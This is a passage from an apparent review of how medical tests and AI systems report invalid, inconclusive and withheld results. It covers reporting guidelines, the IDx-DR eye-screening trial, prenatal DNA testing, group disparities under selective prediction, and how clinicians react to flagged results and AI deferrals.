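Readers can use these six numbers to work out the accuracy under their own clinic's policy. Simel and colleagues also recommended reporting the test yield, which is another name for coverage. In the example, the yield is 88% overall but only 80% among the sick.

They distinguished three kinds of non-result. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet the minimum standard for an adequate test. An intermediate result makes disease more likely than a negative result does, but less likely than a positive one does. An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the doctor's estimate of the probability of disease.

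Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, divide results that are neither positive nor negative into invalid and inconclusive ones. They would put only the inconclusive results in the middle row of the results table, between positive and negative, because those are genuine readings that a repeat test should reproduce. Researchers should report invalid results separately, with their causes, and check whether they are related to the disease. Contamination of a urine sample with skin bacteria is probably unrelated. But in one heart ultrasound study they cite, whether doctors could read the image was related to the amount of calcium in the valve, which was part of what the doctors were looking for.

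This advice suits a blood test that occasionally fails. It suits an AI system with an input-quality gate less well, because nearly everything the gate withholds is an invalid result, so the accuracy table would leave out most of what the gate does. A developer could instead give invalid results their own row in that table, or print the separate table beside the main one and divide it into sick and healthy people in the same way.

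Shinkins and colleagues show how much the handling of inconclusive results can matter, using a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, as a test for bladder cancer. The scan was inconclusive for 111 patients, or 15%. If these patients are excluded, sensitivity is 94%, specificity is 100%, and 99% of patients with a positive scan have cancer. But if the scan replaced the usual first examination of the bladder, patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a second, more invasive examination, so they should be counted as positive. Sensitivity is then 95%, specificity drops to 83%, and only 58% of the patients who have the second examination have cancer.

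The rounded percentages also imply that about 11 of the 111 patients in the middle row had cancer, or 10%, compared with about 20% of all patients in the study. An inconclusive scan therefore made cancer less likely, with a likelihood ratio of a little under 0.5, but a 10% risk is still far too high to discharge a patient without further tests.

Few studies let readers do this. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews of how researchers report test accuracy, covering 1,156 studies, and found that only 35% of the studies adequately reported whether any results were inconclusive or missing.

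When a test produces a number, its designer also decides how wide the inconclusive zone is. There are good reasons to have one. In a doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, Shinkins surveyed family doctors and found that they considered a single cut-off less helpful than two, one for ruling a disease in and one for ruling it out. But widening the zone usually raises the accuracy of the remaining results, so a manufacturer can make a mediocre test look excellent by declaring more results inconclusive. The middle row makes this visible, much as a risk-coverage curve does for an AI model.

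### Intention to diagnose

In drug trials, researchers normally analyze every patient they assigned to a treatment, including those who never took it, because dropping patients afterward can bias the comparison. The intention-to-diagnose approach applies the same idea to tests by analyzing everyone who was supposed to get a diagnosis from the test.

In practice this usually means assuming the worst. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, which pools studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries, counts an unreadable scan as a missed case if the patient turned out to have the disease and as a false alarm if not. Applying this rule to the example with 1,000 people gives a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 85.5%. No clinic could produce both figures at once, because among the people without a result it would have to send home the sick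 and refer the healthy. Both figures are lower limits, so a test that is good enough on both will be good enough under any policy for handling people without a result.

A worst-case estimate can also be out of date. In a related analysis of heart scans, *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, about half of the patients were scanned on older machines with fewer than 64 rows of detectors, and these machines produced most of the unreadable scans. A hospital with a newer scanner should have fewer unreadable scans and better figures.

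A more basic objection to intention to diagnose is that its estimates may be biased. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalyzed 26 studies of heart CT with a statistical model that treats unreadable scans as missing data. The model's estimates were close to those from dropping the unreadable scans, while intention to diagnose gave lower ones. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) cites research that found the intention-to-diagnose estimates substantially biased.

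Whether an accuracy estimate is biased depends on what it is meant to measure. A statistical model that fills in readings for unreadable scans estimates how well doctors would do if every scan were readable, which is useful to an engineer about to improve the scanner. A hospital wants to know what will happen to the patients it sends for a scan next month, some of whom will get no result. For that purpose, an unreadable scan is one of the outcomes, and the model's estimate leaves it out.

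### Methods for missing results

Stahlmann and colleagues reviewed 110 articles to find out what methods researchers have for missing and inconclusive results. The right method depends on why the results are missing, and statisticians distinguish three situations, which eye photos illustrate well:

- A failed internet connection loses photos regardless of who is in them. The remaining photos are a fair sample.
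- Cataracts spoil more photos of older people. The remaining photos are not a fair sample, but if age fully explains the losses, researchers can correct for it because they know everyone's age.
- Bleeding from advanced diabetic eye disease clouds the view. The photo is then missing because of the very thing it would have shown, and nothing on record may reveal this.

One standard correction is multiple imputation. A program fills in each missing result with a plausible value, predicted from information such as age and blood sugar, and repeats this many times with different values. Researchers analyze each completed dataset and combine the answers, so the final margin of error includes the uncertainty about the missing values. Another correction gives extra weight to people who got a result and resemble those who didn't. If only half of the patients over 75 got a result, each patient in that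 half counts twice.

Most of these methods work only in the first two situations. Stahlmann, Kellerhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test*, tried seven of them on simulated data. Most did well when few values were missing. When the chance of a value being missing depended on what the test would have shown, and the other information about the patients was only weakly related to that result, every method gave biased estimates. For small studies in which values are not missing at random, the researchers recommend dropping the missing values, for lack of a better method, and discussing the limitations.

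In their 2023 review, Stahlmann and colleagues found that hardly anyone uses the methods designed for missing or inconclusive results of the test under study. Some of the methods are difficult to apply, and only seven articles included analysis code. The reviewers don't recommend one method over another because nobody had compared them systematically.

A gate's rejections often belong to the third situation, so evaluators of an AI system would do better to collect the missing facts than to estimate them. Everyone who gets no result should still have the reference examination, the best available way to find out who is sick. (If that examination is sometimes inconclusive too, the table needs a third column and has nine cells.) The evaluators can also run the model on the rejected inputs, without showing anyone its answers, and count both the false rejections and the errors that the gate prevented.

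### What STARD and CONSORT-AI require

Two reporting guidelines cover most of these studies. One of them, STARD, applies to studies of test accuracy. Under its item 15, researchers should report how they handled results that were neither positive nor negative, from both the test and the reference examination. The EQUATOR Network's explanation of the item, *Indeterminate results*, encourages them to report how often such results occurred and why, and notes that they make up as much as 40% of results for some tests. It lists several ways of counting them, including the worst case and the best case, but doesn't prescribe one. Researchers can therefore comply with item 15 by stating that they dropped every such result.

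STARD-AI, a version of STARD for AI, appeared in 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, it puts more emphasis on where the data came from, how researchers processed them before analysis, and fairness.

CONSORT-AI covers randomized trials of AI systems. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items to an existing checklist, and three of them bear directly on a gate:

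- Item 4a(ii) asks for the criteria by which the trial accepted or excluded input data, separately from the criteria for participants.
- Item 5(iii) asks how the researchers assessed and handled input that was poor or unavailable.
- Item 19 asks for any analysis of performance errors, or a reason for not doing one.

The first of these closes a loophole. If researchers remove blurred X-rays before the trial begins, the software is never tested on them, and its rate of non-results will be close to zero. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* points out that separate criteria for the input help readers distinguish software that works only in ideal conditions from software that would also work in a real clinic. The third item is less strict, because Liu and colleagues mention the inability to produce an output as one possible performance error but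 let the investigators decide what counts as an error.

Compliance is poor, at least for generative AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 74 reports of medical trials, nearly all of which tested large language models. Item 5(iii) applied to 72 of the reports, and none fully met it. Three of 73 met the item on input criteria, and 27 of 74 met the item on performance errors.

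The zero reflects a strict standard, since a report met item 5(iii) only if it satisfied every applicable question on a list of eight, such as how much of the input was poor, how the researchers identified it, and how it affected the participant's care. Ko and colleagues also argue that some items fit generative AI badly because the guideline was written with conventional systems in mind. A minimum quality is easier to define for an X-ray than for a typed question, but researchers testing a medical chatbot could at least report how many questions lacked a fact the answer depended on, and what the chatbot did about them.

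### The eye-screening trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study that led the FDA to authorize IDx-DR, the eye-screening software that later gave no result for about a quarter of patients in Germany. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Staff with four hours of training photographed each person's eyes for the software. A certified photographer then took more detailed images, which experts graded for more than mild retinopathy.

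Of the 892 people who completed the study, 819 had both a result from the software and an expert grade. The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who didn't. Another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease, had an expert grade but no result because the software classified their photos as insufficient. The published accuracy excludes these 33, but they can be included in a recalculation because experts graded their eyes.

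| How to count the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as in the published analysis | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Refer them all | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |
| Worst case | 173/208 = 83.2% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

The second row is closest to the official instructions. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's summary, includes a warning that a patient with no result should always have an immediate retest or a referral to an eye specialist. Where clinics follow this warning, the ungradable photos reduce specificity by about three points and do not reduce sensitivity.

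In the worst case, sensitivity falls below the trial's 85% goal. The 95% confidence interval, about 77% to 88%, still excludes 75%, the level the trial had to rule out.

Abràmoff and colleagues do publish a worst case, but for a different group, 40 people who had no completed expert grade. Assuming the software was wrong about all 40, they calculate a sensitivity of 80.7%. Adding the ten ungradable patients with the disease would lower it to roughly 77%, and the confidence interval would then extend below 75%. The software is very unlikely to have been wrong every time, so this is no reason to doubt the authorization. But a reader who sees "worst case" could easily assume that it covers everyone without a result.

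(The counts themselves are not quite settled. The FDA's summary gives 33 ungradable patients in one place and 38 in another. With 38, the worst-case specificity would be 85.7% and the sensitivity would not change.)

The trial is too small to show whether an ungradable photo is a sign of disease. Of the 33 patients with ungradable photos, 30% had more than mild retinopathy, against 24% of the rest, and Abràmoff and colleagues describe these rates as comparable. But with so few patients, the true share in the ungradable group could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%, which is consistent with both no relationship and a likelihood ratio of 2.

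Staff effort also kept the number of non-results low. Staff could make three attempts, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and make three more. Only 64.7% of participants completed the set of photos on the first try, and 23.6% needed drops. A clinic that allows one attempt without drops should expect the share of patients without a result to be much closer to a third than to 4%. A validation report should therefore state how many attempts the operators made.

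The company tested a later version of the software on data from the same trial. For this version, Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* lists "diagnosability" as a primary endpoint alongside sensitivity and specificity. This change is sensible because the product then also has to achieve an acceptable rate of non-results.

### A failed test as a warning sign

In prenatal screening, the link between a failed test and disease is much clearer. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta, and a laboratory can examine them for extra chromosomes such as the one that causes Down syndrome. If too little of the DNA in the sample comes from the placenta (the cutoff is often about 4%), the laboratory can't give a reliable result.

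*Cell-free DNA Analysis for Noninvasive Examination of Trisomy* (Norton, Jacobsson and colleagues, 2015) compared cell-free DNA testing with standard screening in pregnant women. The test gave no result for 488 of 16,329 women, or 3.0%. Among those women, 1 in 38 pregnancies had a chromosomal abnormality, compared with 1 in 236 in the whole group. Getting no result therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 6 for a chromosomal abnormality.

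The headline figure covers only women who received a result, and among them the test found all 38 cases of Down syndrome. Three more cases were among the women without a result. If a failed test counts as a miss, the test found 38 of 41 cases, or 93%.

A test can fail for a harmless reason. Heavier women have more of their own DNA in their blood, so the placenta's share is smaller. In the study, women with too little placental DNA had a median weight of 93.7 kilograms, against 65.8 kilograms for women who got a result. But some chromosomal conditions, such as trisomy 18, often come with a small placenta that releases less DNA, and the laboratory measures the same shortage in both cases. A doctor who attributes the failure to a patient's weight will usually be right, but could miss a serious condition in the patients for whom the test failed most often.

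In guidance from 2020, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises doctors to tell patients that a failed test is associated with a higher risk of a chromosomal abnormality, and to offer them genetic counseling, a detailed ultrasound examination and diagnostic testing. A second blood sample gives a result for some women, because the placenta's share of the DNA tends to rise as the pregnancy advances, but waiting for it leaves less time for any decision they might want to make.

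### Who gets no result

Heavier women are one group that gets fewer results from a test, and the eye-screening trial suggests others. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the 73 people who completed the trial but whom they could not analyze, and readers can calculate from their table how common this was in each group.

| Participants | Not analyzable |
|---|---|
| Under 65 | 38 of 604 (6.3%) |
| 65 and over | 35 of 288 (12.2%) |
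| White | 34 of 557 (6.1%) |
| Black | 34 of 265 (12.8%) |
| Clear or artificial lens | 38 of 772 (4.9%) |
| Clouded lens, or lens that could not be graded | 35 of 120 (29.2%) |

The paper reports a significant difference only for the lens, not for race or average age. But in a direct comparison of Black and white participants, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand. A test across all nine racial categories in the table, several of them nearly empty, would be less likely to detect it.

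Of the 73 people, 33 had photos that the software rejected and 40 had no expert grade, so the table can't show how much of the gap came from the software. More cataracts in one group could also explain part of the gap. Race had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity in the trial, but that analysis could include only people who got a result.

Withholding answers can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) let image and text models withhold their least confident answers on five datasets. Average accuracy improved, but the gaps often grew, and accuracy on the remaining answers fell for some groups.

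This can happen when a model has learned a shortcut. In one of the five datasets, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition also have a tube or other medical device that shows up on the X-ray, so a model can learn to look for the device. It may then be confidently wrong about a patient who has fluid but no device. Its correct answers for such patients tend to have low confidence, so a confidence threshold removes them first.

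In a made-up example, a model reads scans from 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the system withholds the 100 answers with the lowest confidence.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before withholding | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Correct answers withheld | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Correct among the released answers | 790 of 820 (96%) | 45 of 80 (56%) | 835 of 900 (93%) |

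Overall accuracy rises by six points, and the product looks safer. But people in group B are more than twice as likely to get no answer, and the answers they do get are worse than before.

Jones and colleagues studied thresholds on the model's confidence. A gate that checks only the input doesn't have this fault, but it can still turn away one group more often than another. The researchers found that withholding results helped every group when they had first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them. It is therefore better to fix the model this way before adding a threshold.

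Equal rates of non-results across groups are not a good goal in themselves. Cataracts cloud the lens of the eye, so if older people have more of them, a system that relies on photos taken through the lens should reject more of their photos. Loosening the limit for them would only replace non-results with wrong answers. It matters more whether those people are then examined another way, and how long they wait.

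### What to report for each group

A validation report should give the following figures separately for each group of patients:

- how many people started, how many attempts they needed, and how many ended up without a result
- the reasons, with invalid, inconclusive and out-of-scope results counted separately
- how many of the people without a result turned out to have the condition
- accuracy among the people who got a result
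- accuracy for everyone, with non-results counted according to the clinic's actual policy
- how many people without a result later got an answer some other way, and after how long
- how many had no reference examination

The fourth figure is necessary even if every group gets results equally often, because an input can pass every quality check and still produce a biased reading, as happens with pulse oximeters on dark skin.

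A validation report should count patients as well as images. If each photo independently has a 5% chance of failing and the system needs four usable photos per patient, about 19% of patients will lack a complete set and get no result. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that 95% of photos are usable.

Evaluators should choose the groups by factors that could plausibly spoil the input or mislead the model. For eye photos, these would include age, cataract and the color of the eye's tissues; for a speech recognizer, accent and speaking volume. Evaluators should also include site and camera type, since an apparent difference between patients may come from differences between clinics.

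The no-result rate is hard to estimate for small groups. If 5 of 50 people in a group get no result, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. If all 30 people in a group get a result, the true no-result rate could still be as high as 10%. The evaluators therefore have to decide before the study which groups they want to compare, and recruit enough people from each. If they can't recruit enough, they should still publish the counts so that others can combine them with counts from other studies.

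## How clinicians respond to flagged and withheld results

An experiment with 259 clinicians suggests that clinicians who get no answer from a gated system decide somewhat differently than they would have without the system, though plans for a gate usually assume they will decide the same way. Withholding wrong predictions spared patients some unnecessary treatment, but the clinicians missed more needed treatments than they did with no AI.

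### Trust and reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes from human factors research the distinction between *trust*, which is an attitude, and *reliance*, which is a choice about what to do. Reliance affects patients, and it often doesn't match the trust that questionnaires measure.

Moyo, Porter and colleagues (2015), in *Use of laboratory test results in patient management by clinicians in Malawi*, interviewed 216 clinicians, of whom 87% had at times doubted a laboratory result. But when a researcher watched clinicians in two hospitals, they used the results of 73 of the 80 tests they ordered. Clinicians can doubt a laboratory's results and still use them because they have no better information. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) likewise had little trust in AI but relied on it heavily, partly because it was available at 2 a.m.

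People can also trust a system that is misleading them. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people in the UK to decide whether each short description referred to a laptop or a jacket. Software suggested the right answer for every clear description. For the ten ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right answer, another group no answer and a third group the wrong answer.

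| Suggestion for ambiguous descriptions | Ambiguous descriptions labeled correctly | Rated trustworthiness of the software, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.88 |

The three trust ratings are nearly the same, even though the wrong suggestions did great harm. In the group that received them, 56% said the suggestions had not influenced their decisions. A hospital therefore can't tell from a staff survey whether a new gate helps, only whether staff like it.

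The figures also give a rough threshold for withholding suggestions. Compared with no suggestion, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 points and right ones raised it by 7. If people react the same way to a mixture, suggestions on ambiguous descriptions help only when more than about 79% (27/34) of them are right.

### An experiment with wrong predictions

Researchers often use simulated clinicians to test the withholding of predictions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, for example, simulates a clinician who always accepts the AI's prediction for certain patients, such as the elderly, and accepts it 20% of the time for the rest. A rule like this doesn't model how clinicians react when told that a prediction has been withheld.

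Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that reaction in clinicians. They chose acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem with three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD, so every case requires three separate decisions.

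The researchers prepared 45 cases from real patients' records, and at least four physicians reviewed each record to establish the correct diagnoses. An AI model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100, with 50 as the cutoff. This produced 135 predictions, and the researchers selected 28, nearly all of them wrong.

Clinicians from hospitals in nine US states each worked through nine cases online, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 bad predictions. Three of the six cases contained at least one bad prediction. The table covers only the decisions those 28 predictions concerned.

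| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

(The last column doesn't quite add up, since error rates of 41% and 42% imply an accuracy of 58% or 59%. Each row comes from a separate statistical model.)

Withholding the bad predictions eliminated almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than clinicians without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

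Clinicians missed more treatments when bad predictions were withheld than when they had no AI, but those who saw the bad predictions missed just as many. A hospital that already uses such a model therefore has good reason to withhold them. For a hospital deciding whether to use the model at all, the other 107 predictions also matter. These were mostly right, and both groups saw them. Accuracy on these decisions was 76% without AI, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who saw deferrals in place of the bad ones. Across all 135 decisions, accuracy was roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. Clinicians using the gated model were the most accurate overall, but accuracy gives equal weight to missed and unneeded treatments.

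The result for missed treatments is also less certain than it looks. The study's main outcome, chosen before it began, was diagnostic accuracy, which was 63% without AI, fell to 53% with bad predictions, and recovered to 62% with deferrals. Clinicians missed 39% of diagnoses without AI and 46% with deferrals, but that difference could be due to chance.

### How a deferral can be read as "no disease"

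Suppose the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure, a score of 10 for COPD, and the message "the model defers to you" for pneumonia. The doctor already has an explanation for the patient's breathing trouble, and pneumonia is easy to leave out because it is the only condition without a number. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have overlooked pneumonia for this reason, since people tend to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. They also suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the model had found nothing.

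The researchers had tried to prevent that second misunderstanding by making clinicians pick the correct explanation of a deferral before they could continue. The correct answer was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But a person can pass this check and still react differently twenty minutes later when looking at a patient's chart.

Clinicians may have read a deferral as "no disease". If so, they should have missed more needed treatments and given fewer unneeded ones than they did without AI, but the rates of unneeded treatment were about the same (41% and 40%). The diagnoses fit this explanation better, since false diagnoses fell from 28% without AI to 21% and missed diagnoses rose. Neither change was statistically significant, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

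Experience with decision-support software may protect against the effect. Among the 78 clinicians who had used such software in their practice, accuracy returned to its starting level of 61% when the model deferred, and missed treatments were 2 points above the level without AI. Among the 181 who had not used it, accuracy recovered from 52% to 55%, compared with 64% without AI, and missed treatments remained 13 points above the level without AI.

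This comparison is exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Profession probably doesn't explain the result, because physicians as a group recovered less than the others. Still, the study can't show that training would produce the same benefit.

The study's design also had limits. The clinicians read written cases online, so they could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison between cases with and without AI, though not the comparison between the two AI groups. The researchers also disclose in an appendix that, because of a sampling error, some clinicians saw the same case twice, first without AI and later with it. They repeated their analysis without the second viewings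 and report that the results did not change.

A larger limit is that the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real gate doesn't have those diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through and withhold many more correct ones. The researchers also chose which predictions to withhold based on whether they were wrong, not on whether the input was poor. If a gate stops a blurred X-ray, the doctor can see the blur and may better understand the deferral, but will also have a harder time making the diagnosis.

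### Wildlife photos, where deferral helped

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) got a more encouraging result with a simpler task. They showed 198 people recruited online 80 photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. An AI model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its hidden prediction was right for exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photos with each of four kinds of message.

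| What the message revealed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages in the paper.)

Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Showing them only the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. Participants already tended to be right on the photos the model got right, so correct predictions had less room to raise accuracy than wrong ones had to lower it.

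Bondi and colleagues think that the deferral message made people concentrate harder because it implied a difficult photo. They did not record how long people took, so they could not check this. The clinicians in the other experiment also seem to have taken a deferral as a sign of difficulty. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the difficulty of the cases 1.27 on average when the model deferred and 1.17 without AI. But both ratings are close to "not at all difficult", so the clinicians may have seen little reason to try harder, even though they got more than a third of the decisions wrong.

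The tasks differ in other ways that could explain the opposite results. In the wildlife task, participants answered one question about each photo, and when the model deferred without showing its prediction, nothing else on the screen suggested an answer. The clinicians saw a deferral beside scores for other diseases, which suggested alternative diagnoses. The wildlife accuracies also combine missed animals with false sightings, so they could hide a shift toward answering "no animal". Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific result will hold for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise.

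One of their findings probably does apply to input-quality gates. On photos that the model got wrong, participants who didn't see its prediction were right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. Both results fit the earlier point that deferring helps only if the person can find out something the model couldn't.

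### Hemolysis warnings and what the doctor expects

A flagged laboratory result gives the doctor a number and a reason to doubt it. This can go wrong, as it did when doctors held off treating a 72-year-old man while they waited for a second potassium test.

There was some reason to doubt his first potassium result, a 7.4 from a hemolyzed sample. In the 66 low-risk patients described earlier, broken cells had raised the typical potassium reading by about half, and an error of that size would turn a true 5.0 into 7.4. But the same set of tests showed that his diseased kidneys had suddenly worsened. By the time the laboratory called with the second result, he was confused and drowsy, and his blood pressure and pulse had fallen.

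Lehman notes that the repeat test could not help the doctors until its result arrived. Until then, they had to rely on the patient's condition and their other data, which supported treatment. The warning justified repeating the test, but the doctors also took it as a reason to delay treatment.

Doctors' expectations strongly affect how they read test results, even when the results carry no warning. Houben, van der Weijden and colleagues followed 87 Dutch family doctors, who received abnormal results for 742 patients (*Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management*, 2010). The doctors interpreted abnormal results as normal 66% of the time when they had thought disease unlikely before the test, and 20% of the time when they had been sure of disease.

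This is often sensible, because many healthy people have a slightly abnormal value, and the results in the first group may have been less abnormal from the start. But a hemolysis warning gives doctors a ready explanation for any high potassium result that seems out of place, so it probably has the most influence on those who didn't expect a high value, whether or not they were right.

Suppressing such results, as one side in the laboratory dispute preferred, carries a similar risk. *Challenges of providing biochemistry results in a patient with Evans syndrome* cites the case of a patient with kidney failure and truly high potassium. The analyzer automatically blocked the patient's results because of severe hemolysis. Nobody in the laboratory discussed the blocked results with the doctors, dialysis started late, and the patient died.

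### Few direct tests of warnings

Cases like these show what can happen, but not how often. Few studies seem to have examined whether clinicians read warnings on compromised results, understand them, or prefer them to a missing value. The South African doctors rated laboratory comments as very useful, but they were judging comments in general, and their ratings measure trust rather than reliance.

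Laboratories mostly don't know how clinicians respond to flagged and withheld results. In *Interpretative comments*, a survey of 162 Croatian laboratories, 92% said that their comments added value to reports, but 72% had no feedback from physicians on whether the comments mattered. Many also said that the quality of their expert opinions was limited by physicians' lack of interest (64%) or their own lack of access to the patient's records (62%). In the European survey by Cadamuro and colleagues, only 28% of the laboratories that checked samples for hemolysis and similar faults had worked out their acceptance policies with clinicians.

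Researchers could easily test directly how doctors respond to flagged and withheld results. They could give doctors the same patient's report with a potassium value alone, a value with a comment, the words "see comment", or no value, and ask what they would do next. If half the patients truly had high potassium, the answers would show both dangerous delays and needless treatment.

### Antibiotics "just in case"

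An inconclusive test result can lead doctors to treat more. In *Hospital physicians’ experiences with procalcitonin*, Christensen, Haug and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 physicians at a Norwegian hospital that had introduced a blood test for procalcitonin 18 months earlier. Procalcitonin rises more in bacterial infections than in viral ones, so the test can help doctors avoid unnecessary antibiotics. Several physicians found it useful when the value was clearly high or low, and one said it made them "brave enough" to stop antibiotics or not start them. But when the value fell in between, they usually gave antibiotics "just in case".

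These were valid readings, so repeating the test on the same blood would not have helped, but better reporting might have. One physician said of the results, "I have no clue what it means." The laboratory printed a single cut-off of 0.1 micrograms per liter beside each result. The hospital's own guidance, which specialists had presented at internal meetings, had several cut-offs. For infections of the airways and lungs, it discouraged continuing antibiotics below 0.25 and recommended continuing them from 0.25 upward. In intensive care, doctors were to consider stopping them below 0.5. A value of 0.2 would look raised on the report even though the guidance advised against continuing antibiotics at that level.

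The Norwegian physicians' habit is the opposite of what happened in the respiratory failure experiment, where clinicians undertreated when the model deferred. Antibiotics were among the treatments in both. A borderline value at least hints at infection, and a doctor who ignores it may later have to explain why. A deferral gives no such hint, and in the experiment it appeared beside other possible diagnoses. The evidence also differs, because the physicians were describing their own habits, and the researchers had mainly invited frequent users of the test. Still, designers can't assume that uncertainty makes doctors err on the safe side. Someone has to find out, for each test, whether doctors treat more or less after a non-result.

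### Too many alarms

Staff who hear many alarms that require no action tend to respond less to all alarms, partly because they don't have time to check every one. This is known as alarm fatigue. Suppose a nurse hears 100 alarms in a shift, where 10 signal real trouble and the rest come from loose electrodes, movement or limits that are too tight. Checking them all at two minutes each would take more than three hours. A nurse who has time to check only half, and can't tell them apart by sound, will miss about five of the ten real ones.

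A signal-quality check can improve these odds. In the study of heart-rhythm alarms described earlier, the comparison with blood pressure would have cut the share of false alarms from 43% to about 23%. A gate can also make things worse if it replaces each false alarm with a "signal poor" alarm at the same volume, which still brings the nurse to the bed. Alarms for equipment faults need to be quieter than alarms about the patient's condition, unless the lost signal was the only protection against something urgent.

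An experiment on financial advice suggests that the amount of advice alone can tire people, even when the advice is sound. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be beneficial, and twice saw "No advice available". The researchers chose those two occasions at random, and all the advice the AI gave was sound.

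The 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest became less likely to follow the AI's advice when they received it on every decision. When their first answer was wrong, they switched to the AI's recommendation 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. When the AI sometimes gave no advice, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. On the last two decisions, for which everyone got advice, these participants accepted it 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes been silent before and 38.2% if it had not. Among the other participants, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes been silent, 68.1% against 73.4%, but this difference could be due to chance.

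Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' reaction to the effort of weighing each recommendation against their own opinion. Their analysis supports this only in part, since reported effort accounts for about 2 of the 15 points. They also cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using AI advice because it took so much effort to evaluate.

People choosing a credit card differ too much from nurses listening to alarms for the percentages to apply to a hospital ward. The result does suggest that withholding an answer leaves the expert with one less thing to evaluate, while flagging it adds one. If a gate flags a third of all results, readers may therefore learn to skip the flags. A designer who can't lower that share should probably flag only the results where a flag would change a decision.

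### Does giving a reason help?

The deferral messages in the clinical and wildlife experiments gave no reason. The evidence so far on whether adding one would help is mostly about how people feel.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated an AI's replies to 18 general questions, some right and some wrong. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Half of the groups with refusals also saw a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

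When the AI refused two questions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When it refused four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. All of these scores are low. People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Refusing some questions also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate. A company that tunes its product to user ratings could therefore easily remove a gate that was working correctly.

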